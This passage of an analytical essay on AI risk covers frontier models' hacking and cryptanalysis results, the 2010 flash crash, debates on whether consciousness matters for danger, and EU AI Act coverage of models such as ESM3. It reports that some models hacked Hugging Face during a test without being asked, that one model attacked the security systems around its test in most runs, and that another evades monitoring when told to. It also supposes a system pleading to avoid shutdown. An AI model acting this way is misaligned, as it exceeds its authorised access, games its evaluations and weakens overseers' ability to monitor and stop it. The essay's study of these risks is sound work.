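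A comparison with older tools suggests that some breadth helped. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Many of these tools are fuzzers, which Narayanan and Kapoor use as an example of narrow but superhuman programs. Mythos Preview, by contrast, typically reads the code, guesses what might go wrong, and runs the program to check. The flaw itself was not very dangerous, since Anthropic thought it would be hard to turn into an attack.

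The size of the leap depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting one. On an index of about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million worth of access to Mythos Preview, so they may have found more because they searched more. The maintainers of curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

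The model could also carry out attacks with many steps. In a test reported in the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model. But the testers had told it to attack and given it access to the network, which nobody was defending, and it was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

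Early users said they still had to direct the models, check the findings and decide how to act on them, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Anthropic paid security professionals to check reports before sending them to the software's maintainers. The professionals agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases they reviewed, so these checks may become less necessary.

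Maintainers fixed flaws much more slowly than the model found them. When Anthropic announced the model, they had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that institutions adapt slowly, but here the delay helps attackers. Anthropic at first limited access to companies and organisations that maintain important software, to give defenders a head start.

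#### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It was the company's first model to reach that level, according to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2026). Under the criteria in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all levels of severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

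Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of attacks on known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones, and Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system. OpenAI wrote the threshold and judged the result itself, but the rating also had drawbacks for the company, since it delayed parts of the model's development and restricted access to the most advanced abilities.

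The two conditions fit different views of danger, but neither requires anything like the full range of human abilities. The first describes great depth in one field, while the second requires a system to turn a vague aim into a plan, which is closer to Carlsmith's agentic planning.

OpenAI lists two ways Astra could do serious harm. Criminals could misuse it, or it could take unauthorised action by itself. Other OpenAI models had already taken unauthorised action in July, when they inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a hacking test (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

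Of all the cases here, this came closest to an AI choosing its own target. OpenAI set the original goal of doing well on the test but did not ask for an attack on another company. OpenAI later used the hardest tasks from the same test to check whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none.

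Breadth did add to the danger in this case. The agents had enough general knowledge to recognise another route to a good result and enough skill to take it, whereas a fuzzer has no model of anything outside the program it is testing. Explaining what the agents did doesn't require assuming that they wanted power, because a system that pursues a score hard enough may treat a restriction as another obstacle.

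Astra's better behaviour is encouraging, but the tests that found no attacks are less reassuring than they would be for a model whose reasoning was easier to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra reveals less incriminating information in its written reasoning than its predecessor did, and that it can sometimes evade monitoring when testers tell it to.

#### Weaknesses in cryptography

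Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps passwords, payments and messages private. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two improved attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One targeted HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and the other targeted a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

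Experts still had to judge one of these results. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check the attack on HAWK by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed. A computer-checked proof can help confirm it, but someone who knows the field has to check that it proves the right statement.

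A more serious announcement followed on December 5, when OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. The newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. The US National Security Agency had already called the recent discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

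The researchers were looking for weaknesses, so people supplied the goal. The statement does not describe the models, so outsiders can't tell how much breadth contributed to the discovery. Even if it takes a general system to discover a dangerous technique, a very simple one may be enough to apply it. Once somebody has written down a mathematical weakness, any program that can carry out the steps can exploit it. The same is true of many of the attacks that Mythos Preview wrote.

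### The flash crash of 2010

A weakness in cryptography could do great damage because so many systems rely on the same mathematics. Financial markets have a similar problem, since thousands of trading programs react to the same prices. On May 6, 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

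At 2:32 p.m., a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The investor used a program with a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of the same size had taken more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them again, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This raised the trading volume without adding many real buyers, and the selling program's rule did not distinguish this extra volume from real demand. If volume doubled from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, for example, the program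 would raise its sales from 4,500 a minute to 9,000.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically because of the sudden price changes, and some firms withdrew from the market while their staff worked out what was happening. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% higher or lower than a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

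Others dispute how much the selling program contributed to the crash. CME Group, which owns the exchange, pointed out that the program accounted for less than 9% of trading while it ran. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with using software to place large orders he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. How much his orders contributed is also uncertain.

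The selling program was far simpler than MegaSyn or a chess engine, and most people would hesitate to call it AI. Its owner chose the goal, and the program did as instructed. A more general program would probably have been safer, because almost any human trader who saw prices collapsing would have slowed down or stopped.

The crash therefore fits the third view best. The damage came from the program's connections and other traders' reactions, rather than from any great ability. But the end of the crash supports part of the generality view. A five-second pause was enough to stop the fall in the E-Mini, partly because none of the programs recognised the attempt to stop them or had a way to resist it.

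### No global catastrophe so far

None of these cases came close to Sotala's standard of ten million deaths. Nobody made MegaSyn's molecules, the phages do not infect people, and the market recovered most of its losses within half an hour. People who think the dangers of AI are speculative can fairly point out that no AI system, narrow or general, has yet caused a global catastrophe.

Such a short record can't establish that AI is safe, however. If five independent attempts to cause a catastrophe had all failed, one could rule out only a chance of success above about 45% per attempt by the usual statistical standard, because at 45% all five would still fail about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). These cases were not attempts to cause a catastrophe, and most were tests by people who wanted to prevent harm. They kept human viruses out of the training data, restricted access to Mythos Preview and withheld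 the details of the cryptographic weaknesses. The outcome depended partly on their caution, which others may not share.

The cases are more useful for checking particular steps in the arguments. They show that a narrow model can design a working virus, that general training can produce expert hacking skills nobody specifically aimed for, and that a simple program can disrupt a whole market. No one has yet observed the later steps, such as an AI-assisted attacker producing and spreading a new pathogen, or an AI system holding out for long against people trying to shut it down. Estimates of those risks still depend on inference, whether the system is narrow or general.

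## Whether consciousness is needed for consequential behaviour

The market fell on the day of the flash crash even though the program that sold $4.1 billion worth of contracts presumably felt nothing. Yet many people and films assume that AI will become dangerous when it becomes conscious. Some philosophers have taken comfort in a similar idea, that machines can't turn against people if they can't be conscious. Both views depend on what "conscious" means.

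### Experience and access

*On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) distinguishes two properties that are both called consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee, hear a drill or have a toothache. Block says he can't define it without circularity and can only point to examples. Information is access-conscious if the system holding it can use it as a premise in reasoning, to guide action rationally, and to guide speech. Block doesn't insist on speech, because he wants to include animals such as chimpanzees.

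Phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness usually occur together, so Block looks for cases where they might separate. Someone deep in conversation may notice at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's account, she experienced the noise all along but had access to it only from noon.

Block's opposite case starts from blindsight, in which damage to the visual cortex leaves part of a person's field of view blind. If an experimenter flashes a line there, some patients report seeing nothing but can reliably guess whether it was vertical or horizontal, though they don't use the information unprompted. Block imagines a "superblindsighter" who has learned to prompt himself, so he just knows the line is there without any experience of seeing it. Block knew of no such person, and Kobes (1995), in *Access and what it is like*, denied that these cases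 show one kind of consciousness occurring without the other.

For AI, the distinction matters because access consciousness is a set of abilities. An agent that reads an error message, changes its plan and tells the user why comes close to Block's description, whether or not it feels anything. An agent without this access would be less dangerous, since it couldn't use what it knew to decide what to do. Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) makes a similar point about "functional consciousness", which it predicts will rise with a system's intelligence and therefore treats as relevant to safety. The dispute is about whether experience also matters.

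### Why experience seems to add nothing

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks the reader to imagine analysing a program and finding from its code that it will form and carry out a plan to destroy the human race, much as a chess program forms and carries out a plan to beat its opponent. Learning that the program will also be conscious when it runs would not change this prediction, because the prediction came from the code. Russell concludes that what matters is "competence, not consciousness".

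His argument amounts to a claim about probabilities:

P(harm | abilities, aims, situation, experience) = P(harm | abilities, aims, situation)

The vertical bar means "given", and the situation includes the tools a system can use and the safeguards around it. If someone already knows everything on the right-hand side, learning that the system has experiences doesn't change their estimate of the chance of harm. For example, Claude Mythos Preview's attacks on Firefox are equally dangerous whether or not the model felt anything as it wrote them.

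The neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen (2025) reaches the same conclusion in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* by imagining a magic wand that makes an AI conscious and changes nothing else. He thinks using it on a current model would produce a conscious being about as intelligent as a cockroach or a mouse, which could hardly bring about doomsday. That estimate looks too low for systems that prove famous theorems, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because the wand wouldn't give a very capable system any new abilities either.

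VanRullen also considers the possibility that today's models are already conscious, as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton believes. If they are, he notes, people have survived the arrival of conscious AI, so it does not immediately cause extinction. This is a fair answer to the film plot in which a machine becomes conscious and attacks, but it is not evidence of what more capable systems might do.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the name "hard problem" to the question of why physical processes give rise to experience. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) summarises the problem by saying that no account of a system's functions or computations answers this question. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. They disagree about whether zombies are possible, but an army of them would, by definition, take as much territory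 as an army of ordinary soldiers.

Behaviour is also a poor guide to experience. Butlin and Lappas (2025) report in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* that Chalmers considered four possible signs of consciousness in language models: their reports of being conscious, the impression they make on some users, their skill in conversation and their general intelligence. He judged that none was yet strong evidence. Krakovna advises people to speak of an AI's capabilities rather than its intelligence, partly because intelligence can be confused with consciousness.

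Russell overstates his case when he writes that no behaviour requires consciousness, since he also writes that nobody knows anything about consciousness. His thought experiment works even if some behaviour does require it. If only a conscious program could produce the plan, someone who had found the plan in the code would still have all the warning they needed.

In practice, nobody can read a large model's aims from its billions of parameters the way Russell's imaginary analyst does. Consciousness could be a clue to those aims if conscious systems tended to have different aims from unconscious ones, but relying on it would be odd because it is harder to detect than the aims themselves. Evaluators can at least look for evidence of an agent's aims by observing how it behaves when it appears to be unmonitored.

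### Searle's objection

John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that consciousness made all the difference. His 2014 article "What Your Computer Can't Know" reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the New York Review of Books. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, quotes the central passages. Searle accepts that nobody needs to care whether a computer that flies planes or wins at chess is conscious. But if the worry is a superintelligence that sets out to destroy people, he says, "it is important that the malicious motivation should be real". His argument has three steps:

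1. A machine can set out to destroy humanity only if it has real beliefs, desires and motives.
2. Only a conscious being has real beliefs, desires and motives.
3. Computers are not conscious.

In John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the "Chinese room", a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His replies persuade people outside that he understands Chinese, but he understands none of it. Searle concludes that running a program can't by itself produce understanding. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports his point that an artificial heart pumps blood, while a computer model of a heart pumps nothing. Searle would say that, in the same way, a model of a desire is not a desire.

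Searle's objection is a useful warning against careless language, because people who say that an AI "wants" something can easily start expecting it to be proud, resentful or afraid, as a person with the same goal might be. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, summarises the comforting side of Searle's view, which is that computers are no more likely to rise up than tables and chairs, and that a computer won't feel subjugated or object if people rewrite its instructions to stay in charge.

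#### Pursuing a goal without real desires

Russell's example of a simple goal-seeker is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims for longer when it senses that glucose is increasing and tumbles more when glucose is decreasing. It therefore tends to reach glucose wherever the glucose is. It has no brain, and an observer can predict which way it will go without deciding whether it feels hunger.

Häggström makes the same point about machines in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* He grants Searle that a computer has no real desires and calls what it has instead "z-desires" (z for zombie). A chess program has a z-desire to win. By playing many fast games against versions of itself and adjusting how it values positions, it may develop a z-desire to put both its rooks on the same file, which no programmer told it to do. Its opponent has to deal with those rooks whether or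 not the program's desires are real.

Häggström then applies this to Bostrom's imaginary AI that is programmed to make as many paperclips as possible. If a chess program can acquire a z-desire about rooks because it helps to win, a superintelligence could acquire a z-desire to remove people because they might interfere with making paperclips. Searle could deny that this was malice, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require malice. The chess example shows that a lack of real desires wouldn't stop such an AI from trying, but not that the AI would have the ability or opportunity to succeed.

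Häggström's other example, a computer copy of a human brain, is weaker. He relies on Searle's admission that a computer could in principle duplicate all of a brain's outward behaviour. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, doubts that anyone could replace even one neuron with an exact silicon equivalent. Some neurons, for example, seem to fire in order to clear waste from their own metabolism, so a perfect replacement would need a metabolism too. If Seth is right, his objection weakens the example of the brain copy but not that of the chess program.

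The comparison with the heart also fails for much of what AI does. A simulated heart can't move blood, which is a physical substance, but a simulated chess player plays real chess because a move is only information. Similarly, a program that simulates a burglar breaks into a real computer if it sends the right commands over a real network. Pietarinen defends Searle on the grounds that information is a property of signs linked to minds that interpret them. But a machine can use a stolen password to open an account even if the password means nothing to it.

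Recent events are hard to reconcile with Levine's picture of computers that simply stay within their instructions. The OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face without being asked to, and their reasons can be explained without a theory of what they felt. Hibbard thinks Searle is mistaken, because the danger lies in a system's behaviour. He adds that a system might cause harm without ill will, by deluding itself about its surroundings or by changing the people whose approval it is meant to earn.

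#### Misuse needs no machine motive

Searle limited his conclusion to computers that kill people "all by themselves". He found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight, and Levine accepts that people can misuse computers as they misuse other tools. The objection therefore does not apply to misuse. MegaSyn proposed toxic molecules without any motive. A person who made one to poison someone would have supplied the motive, and accidents do not require one.

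Searle may still be right about blame. If a machine has no real motives, it makes no sense to call it guilty, and the people who built or used it are responsible for what it does. This gives them reason to take more care, since a machine without motives can still harm people.

### If flexible thought requires consciousness

A better reason not to worry about unconscious machines would be that they can't do certain things. Block discusses an argument of Searle's that would support this. Some people with epilepsy have seizures while walking, driving or playing the piano and carry on mechanically, apparently without consciousness. They lose their flexibility and creativity along with it, so Searle inferred that one function of consciousness is to promote both. If that were also true of machines, an unconscious AI would be stuck in routines, and people could outwit it.

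Block argues that this reasoning is confused. During the seizure, information no longer reaches the parts of the mind that reason and choose. This loss of access alone could explain the mechanical behaviour. The case therefore doesn't show that the missing experience had made flexible thought possible, though Block doesn't rule that out. He compares experience to the water in a hydraulic computer, which is essential to that computer's calculations even though an electrical computer could do the same ones without water. Likewise, experience could be essential to flexible thought in people but unnecessary in a machine that achieves it differently.

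#### Theories that give consciousness a job

Several scientific theories link consciousness to a function. In global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work side by side, such as vision, memory and the control of movement. Only a few pieces of information can enter a shared workspace at a time. The workspace broadcasts them to all the other processes, and the theory identifies consciousness with this broadcast. If someone smells smoke, for example, the broadcast lets her remember the pan on the stove, plan a way out and shout a warning.

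According to global workspace theory, a chess engine doesn't need consciousness, because it performs only one task and has no other processes to broadcast information to. A general-purpose agent that combines sight, memory, language and planning might need something like a workspace. If having a workspace is enough for consciousness, general AI might have to be conscious even though narrow AI doesn't.

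In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues turned this theory and four other groups of theories into a checklist of indicators, which are features of a system's computations that would make consciousness more likely. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the checklist has 14 indicators. Butlin, Long and colleagues concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators. Their follow-up, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), uses the indicators to adjust how confident one should be that a given system is conscious.

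Researchers still disagree about whether current models are conscious. *The Sentience Readiness Index* mentions an argument that language agents may already meet the conditions of global workspace theory, but notes that this is not the consensus. AI Frontiers' *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (2025) argues that nobody can reasonably dismiss the possibility now. Part of its evidence is that when Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely, they discussed consciousness in every conversation. VanRullen would give this little weight, because developers train language models on objectives that encourage them to talk about themselves as people do. He thinks experience requires "grounding", the learned links between a symbol and what it stands for. People connect the word "chocolate" with a taste, a smell and perhaps a grandmother's kitchen, whereas a language model connects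 it mainly with other words.

#### What a link between consciousness and ability would mean

VanRullen takes seriously the possibility that some advanced abilities require consciousness. He calls this "conscious supremacy", by analogy with the tasks that quantum computers might do far more easily than ordinary ones. These abilities could include general reasoning, forming concepts and monitoring one's own thinking. If so, companies racing to build AGI would have to make their systems conscious, on purpose or by accident, and the most dangerous systems would tend to be conscious.

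Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 100 advanced AI systems. Sixty are narrow and unconscious, and 3 of those are dangerous. Forty are general and therefore conscious, and 20 of those are dangerous. Conscious systems are then ten times as likely to be dangerous as unconscious ones (50% versus 5%). But an evaluator who already knew that a system was general would learn nothing more about its danger from hearing that it was conscious. An evaluator who checked only for consciousness would also miss the three dangerous narrow systems.

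Comfort would require a second assumption, that computers can't be conscious. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, defends a version of it. He argues that consciousness depends on being alive and that computation of the ordinary digital kind is probably not enough. He doesn't claim that this makes AI safe. In his view intelligence is about what a system does and consciousness is about what it is like to be that system, though he allows that consciousness might be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. The two assumptions can combine in four ways:

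| | Computers can have experience | Computers can't have experience |
|---|---|---|
| **General intelligence requires experience** | General AI will be conscious, but narrow AI need not be | Digital AI will never become general, but narrow AI can still be dangerous |
| **General intelligence doesn't require experience** | General AI may or may not be conscious | General AI is possible and will feel nothing |

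Only the view in the top right-hand cell offers any protection, mainly against loss of control. It is a prediction about ability, so evidence of what digital systems can do can count against it. Someone who holds this view should be able to name a task that no digital system will ever do. In March 2026, working out an unfamiliar game without instructions might have seemed a good candidate, but by September AI was doing well at the small games of ARC-AGI-3.

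Machines may still be incapable of harder forms of flexible thought. But if a machine passes a test that someone has said requires consciousness, either the test never required it or the machine is conscious. Nobody would have to find out which before taking precautions, because the danger would come from what the machine could do.

### How consciousness, or belief in it, could change the risk

Conscious experience could still affect what an AI cares about. VanRullen describes a scenario in which conscious systems are safer because they feel empathy and so avoid causing pain. He quotes the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who warns that without the capacity for empathy "our computers are sociopaths" and considers it urgent to make them conscious. At least two companies say they want to promote artificial consciousness partly to reduce existential risk.

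This is a weak safeguard. VanRullen says that consciousness may be necessary for empathy but not sufficient, since empathy towards people might also require something like a human body and an ability to model other minds. He also points out that people are conscious and have created most of the existential threats so far. Knowing what others feel is also different from caring about it. Good swindlers are skilled at knowing what others feel, and a system that could model people's feelings without caring about them would be better at manipulating them.

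Consciousness might also give an AI a grievance. VanRullen imagines people treating conscious machines as mindless tools until an advanced one strikes back in response to this treatment. The AI would have to have experiences that feel bad to it, and he notes that a conscious AI need not have any. It would also have to be able to do serious harm, so consciousness in a weak system would be more a moral problem than a threat to human survival.

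People's beliefs about AI consciousness can change the risk even if no machine is conscious. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told the *Washington Post* that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious and had feelings. Google fired him for breaking its confidentiality rules. Seth warns that if people give AI systems rights, they may be unable to turn off systems that act against human interests. VanRullen adds that some users might hurt themselves or others to serve what they believe are an AI's interests.

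Because of this reluctance, people could lose control of less capable systems than they otherwise would. If its operator hesitates to switch it off, a system can keep running without copying itself onto other computers or disabling its off switch. It could make the operator hesitate by pleading for its life, which any current chatbot can do fluently. This danger applies mostly to systems that talk. As Seth points out, nobody seems to claim that AlphaFold is conscious, although its inner workings are rather similar to a language model's.

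MIT Technology Review's *Minds of machines* (2023) warns that people who overlook a conscious AI might torture a being whose interests matter, while people who see consciousness where there is none might sacrifice human safety for nothing. VanRullen notes that the remedies conflict, since preventing the first mistake requires persuading the public that machines deserve moral concern, and preventing the second requires persuading them that machines only seem conscious.

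*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) presents a third approach, which is to ask about valence, or whether a system's states are good or bad for it, because this may be easier to assess than consciousness. In an emergency, people may not have to settle either question first. Switching a program off need not destroy it, so a company can stop a system, keep its files and decide later what, if anything, it owes the system.

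## How laws and company rules separate narrow from general systems

Lawmakers and developers have to decide which AI systems to test and monitor, and they have tried three approaches. The European Union first considers whether a model is general. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their models for specific dangerous abilities. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a stricter limit for one sensitive field, biology.

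### The European Union's test of generality

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning those who develop such models and put them on the European market. All providers must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and most must also document the model for regulators and customers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists further duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". These providers must test the model, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

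Only a general-purpose model can fall into the group that faces stricter rules. The European Commission's *Article 3* sets three main conditions for counting as general-purpose. The model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into a variety of other systems. Models that developers use only for research or prototyping are exempt until they reach the market.

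The Act does not specify how much generality is significant, or whether performing many tasks within one science would count. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law, support different answers. Under recital 98, a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data without human labelling. Recital 99 suggests a narrower category, because its typical examples are models that generate text, audio, images or video.

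#### A quick test based on compute and language

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer providers something easier to check. The Commission thought it impossible to list every ability that a general model should have, so it chose two signs of generality. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it has both:

- Its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations, or individual calculations, to train it.
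- It can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

The number of operations, known as training compute, reflects both the size of the model and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word. By this rule, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The draft guidelines set a lower threshold of 10²² operations, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that its examples of smaller models, which came from universities and research non-profits, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

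The Commission included language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. In its view, no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

Neither of the two signs, high training compute and the ability to generate language, is decisive. The Commission would not call a speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations general-purpose if it could do nothing else well, even though it produces text and exceeds the compute threshold. A chess model trained with the same amount of compute would not count either, because it also cannot generate language. A model that does not show both signs still counts if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality. Any disputed case therefore depends on the meaning of "significant generality", which the guidelines were supposed to clarify. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of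 Justice can give an authoritative answer.

#### From general-purpose to systemic risk

A general-purpose model can enter the stricter group in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes the amendments of July 2026. Either it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to theirs. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total, 100 times the threshold for generality.

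A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and the stricter duties apply while the Commission decides. Good safeguards do not exempt a model, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing a systemic risk, which the provider still has to assess.

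The standard is relative, and the Commission expects it to rise as models improve. This limits the strictest rules to a few leading developers, but it is poorly suited to preventing disasters. A model that can help a novice make a weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2029, even if it is far behind the leading models by then.

The Act does regulate narrow systems through its separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which depend on what people use a system for. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), these rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to safety components in certain products. A simple program that helps to run a power grid may therefore face strict duties, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on deployment. The law firm does not mention protein design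 among these uses.

### Why ESM3 may escape the rules

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. The models work with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and biological function. A user supplies some of this information, such as part of a sequence and a few keywords about the protein's intended function, and the model fills in the rest. The user can design new proteins by repeating this process. The models have 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, but the other two are available only through an online service with safety filters.

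Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 seems to fall into a blind spot in the Act. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Systemic risk is a category for general-purpose models only.
2. ESM3 generates proteins, so it does not generate language in the sense the guidelines seem to intend.
3. The guidelines give models of "physical systems" as an example of what is not general-purpose, and a protein model looks like one of these.
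4. ESM3 took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the amount at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities.
5. The Commission could designate a model below that amount, but only if the model is general-purpose in the first place.

Because of the fifth step, a model that works only with biological sequences will probably never be assessed under Annex XIII of the Act. This is odd because the annex, which contains the criteria for designating a model, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output to consider.

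Sources disagree about the fourth step. Qureshi and colleagues give the figure of about 10²⁴ operations for the smallest ESM3 model, but Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gives it for the largest in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (2025). The rule of thumb supports Hopkins. Training the smallest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, on the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report would take only about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations. A single pass through the same data would take about 4.5 × 10²³ operations for the largest model, which has 98 billion parameters, and several passes could account for the rest. If Hopkins is right, the smallest model, which is the only one that anyone can download, is also below the Commission's compute threshold for generality.

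#### The argument that it should not escape

Hopkins suggests two ways to bring the largest ESM3 model under the Act without changing the law. The Commission could say that protein sequences are a language, since the guidelines don't specify that the language must be human. Or it could use the exception for models that display significant generality without meeting the usual criterion. She compares ESM3's large store of biological knowledge and its ability to reason across sequence, shape and function to the Commission's reasons for singling out language.

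The argument that proteins have a language is the weaker of the two. The guidelines describe language as text or speech, and Qureshi and colleagues, who also want ESM3 regulated, think the guidelines leave little room for anything but human language. Even if proteins did count as a language, that would not be enough, because the speech-transcription model generates human language and is still too narrow.

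ESM3's classification therefore depends on whether its tasks are varied enough. It can generate new proteins, predict a protein's shape from its sequence, find a sequence that would fold into a given shape, and identify what a protein does. These might be four different tasks to a biologist but variations on one task to a lawyer comparing ESM3 with a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes the biologist's view, since it covers only general-purpose AI but includes the genome model Evo 2 and AlphaFold 3.

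The Act's purpose also favours covering biological models. Recital 110 lists lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk, and the accompanying code of practice requires companies that sign it to assess the risk of biological weapons. Hopkins adds that language models mainly increase the number of people who could attempt an attack, whereas biological models could also make an attack much deadlier. If so, a law that covers language models but not biological models would miss the worst outcomes.

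Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine:

- The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 as it stands.
- It could revise its guidelines, for example by accepting generality within a specialised field.
- Lawmakers could amend Article 51 so that a model meeting the Annex XIII criteria has systemic risk whether or not it is general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls, which cover some biotechnology but not the weights of biological models, or its proposed Biotech Act.

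They consider designation the easiest option in the short term and would like revised guidelines alongside it. Hopkins prefers general guidance to case-by-case decisions, because models that nobody brought to the Commission's attention would otherwise stay unregulated.

#### The best case for leaving it out

The reason for the Act's rules on general-purpose models hardly applies to ESM3. The Commission justifies the rules on the grounds that developers build many AI systems on such models and need to know what the models can do. If someone builds a hiring tool, a tutor and a legal assistant on the same language model, the model's faults carry over to all three. Faults in a protein model like ESM3 mostly affect people who work with proteins, and those people normally test the model's designs in a laboratory.

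The mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII also does not necessarily mean that the definition covers narrow biological models. Lawmakers may have been thinking of a broad model that handles DNA as well as text. Such a model would pass the test of generality, so the criterion would have a use even under a strict reading of the definition.

Nobody has shown that ESM3 would help an attacker succeed. Qureshi and colleagues rated its effect on each step of an attack from its documentation, without experiments, and they admit that their model of an attack combines obstacles such as getting materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection into a single step. The benefit of regulating such models is therefore uncertain, while requirements for testing, security and reporting would burden small companies and research groups as well as large ones. In a talk summarised in *Governance Challenges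 of Biological AI Models* (2025), Hopkins warns that testing can itself be dangerous, because trying to make a biological model produce something harmful may generate information that an attacker could use.

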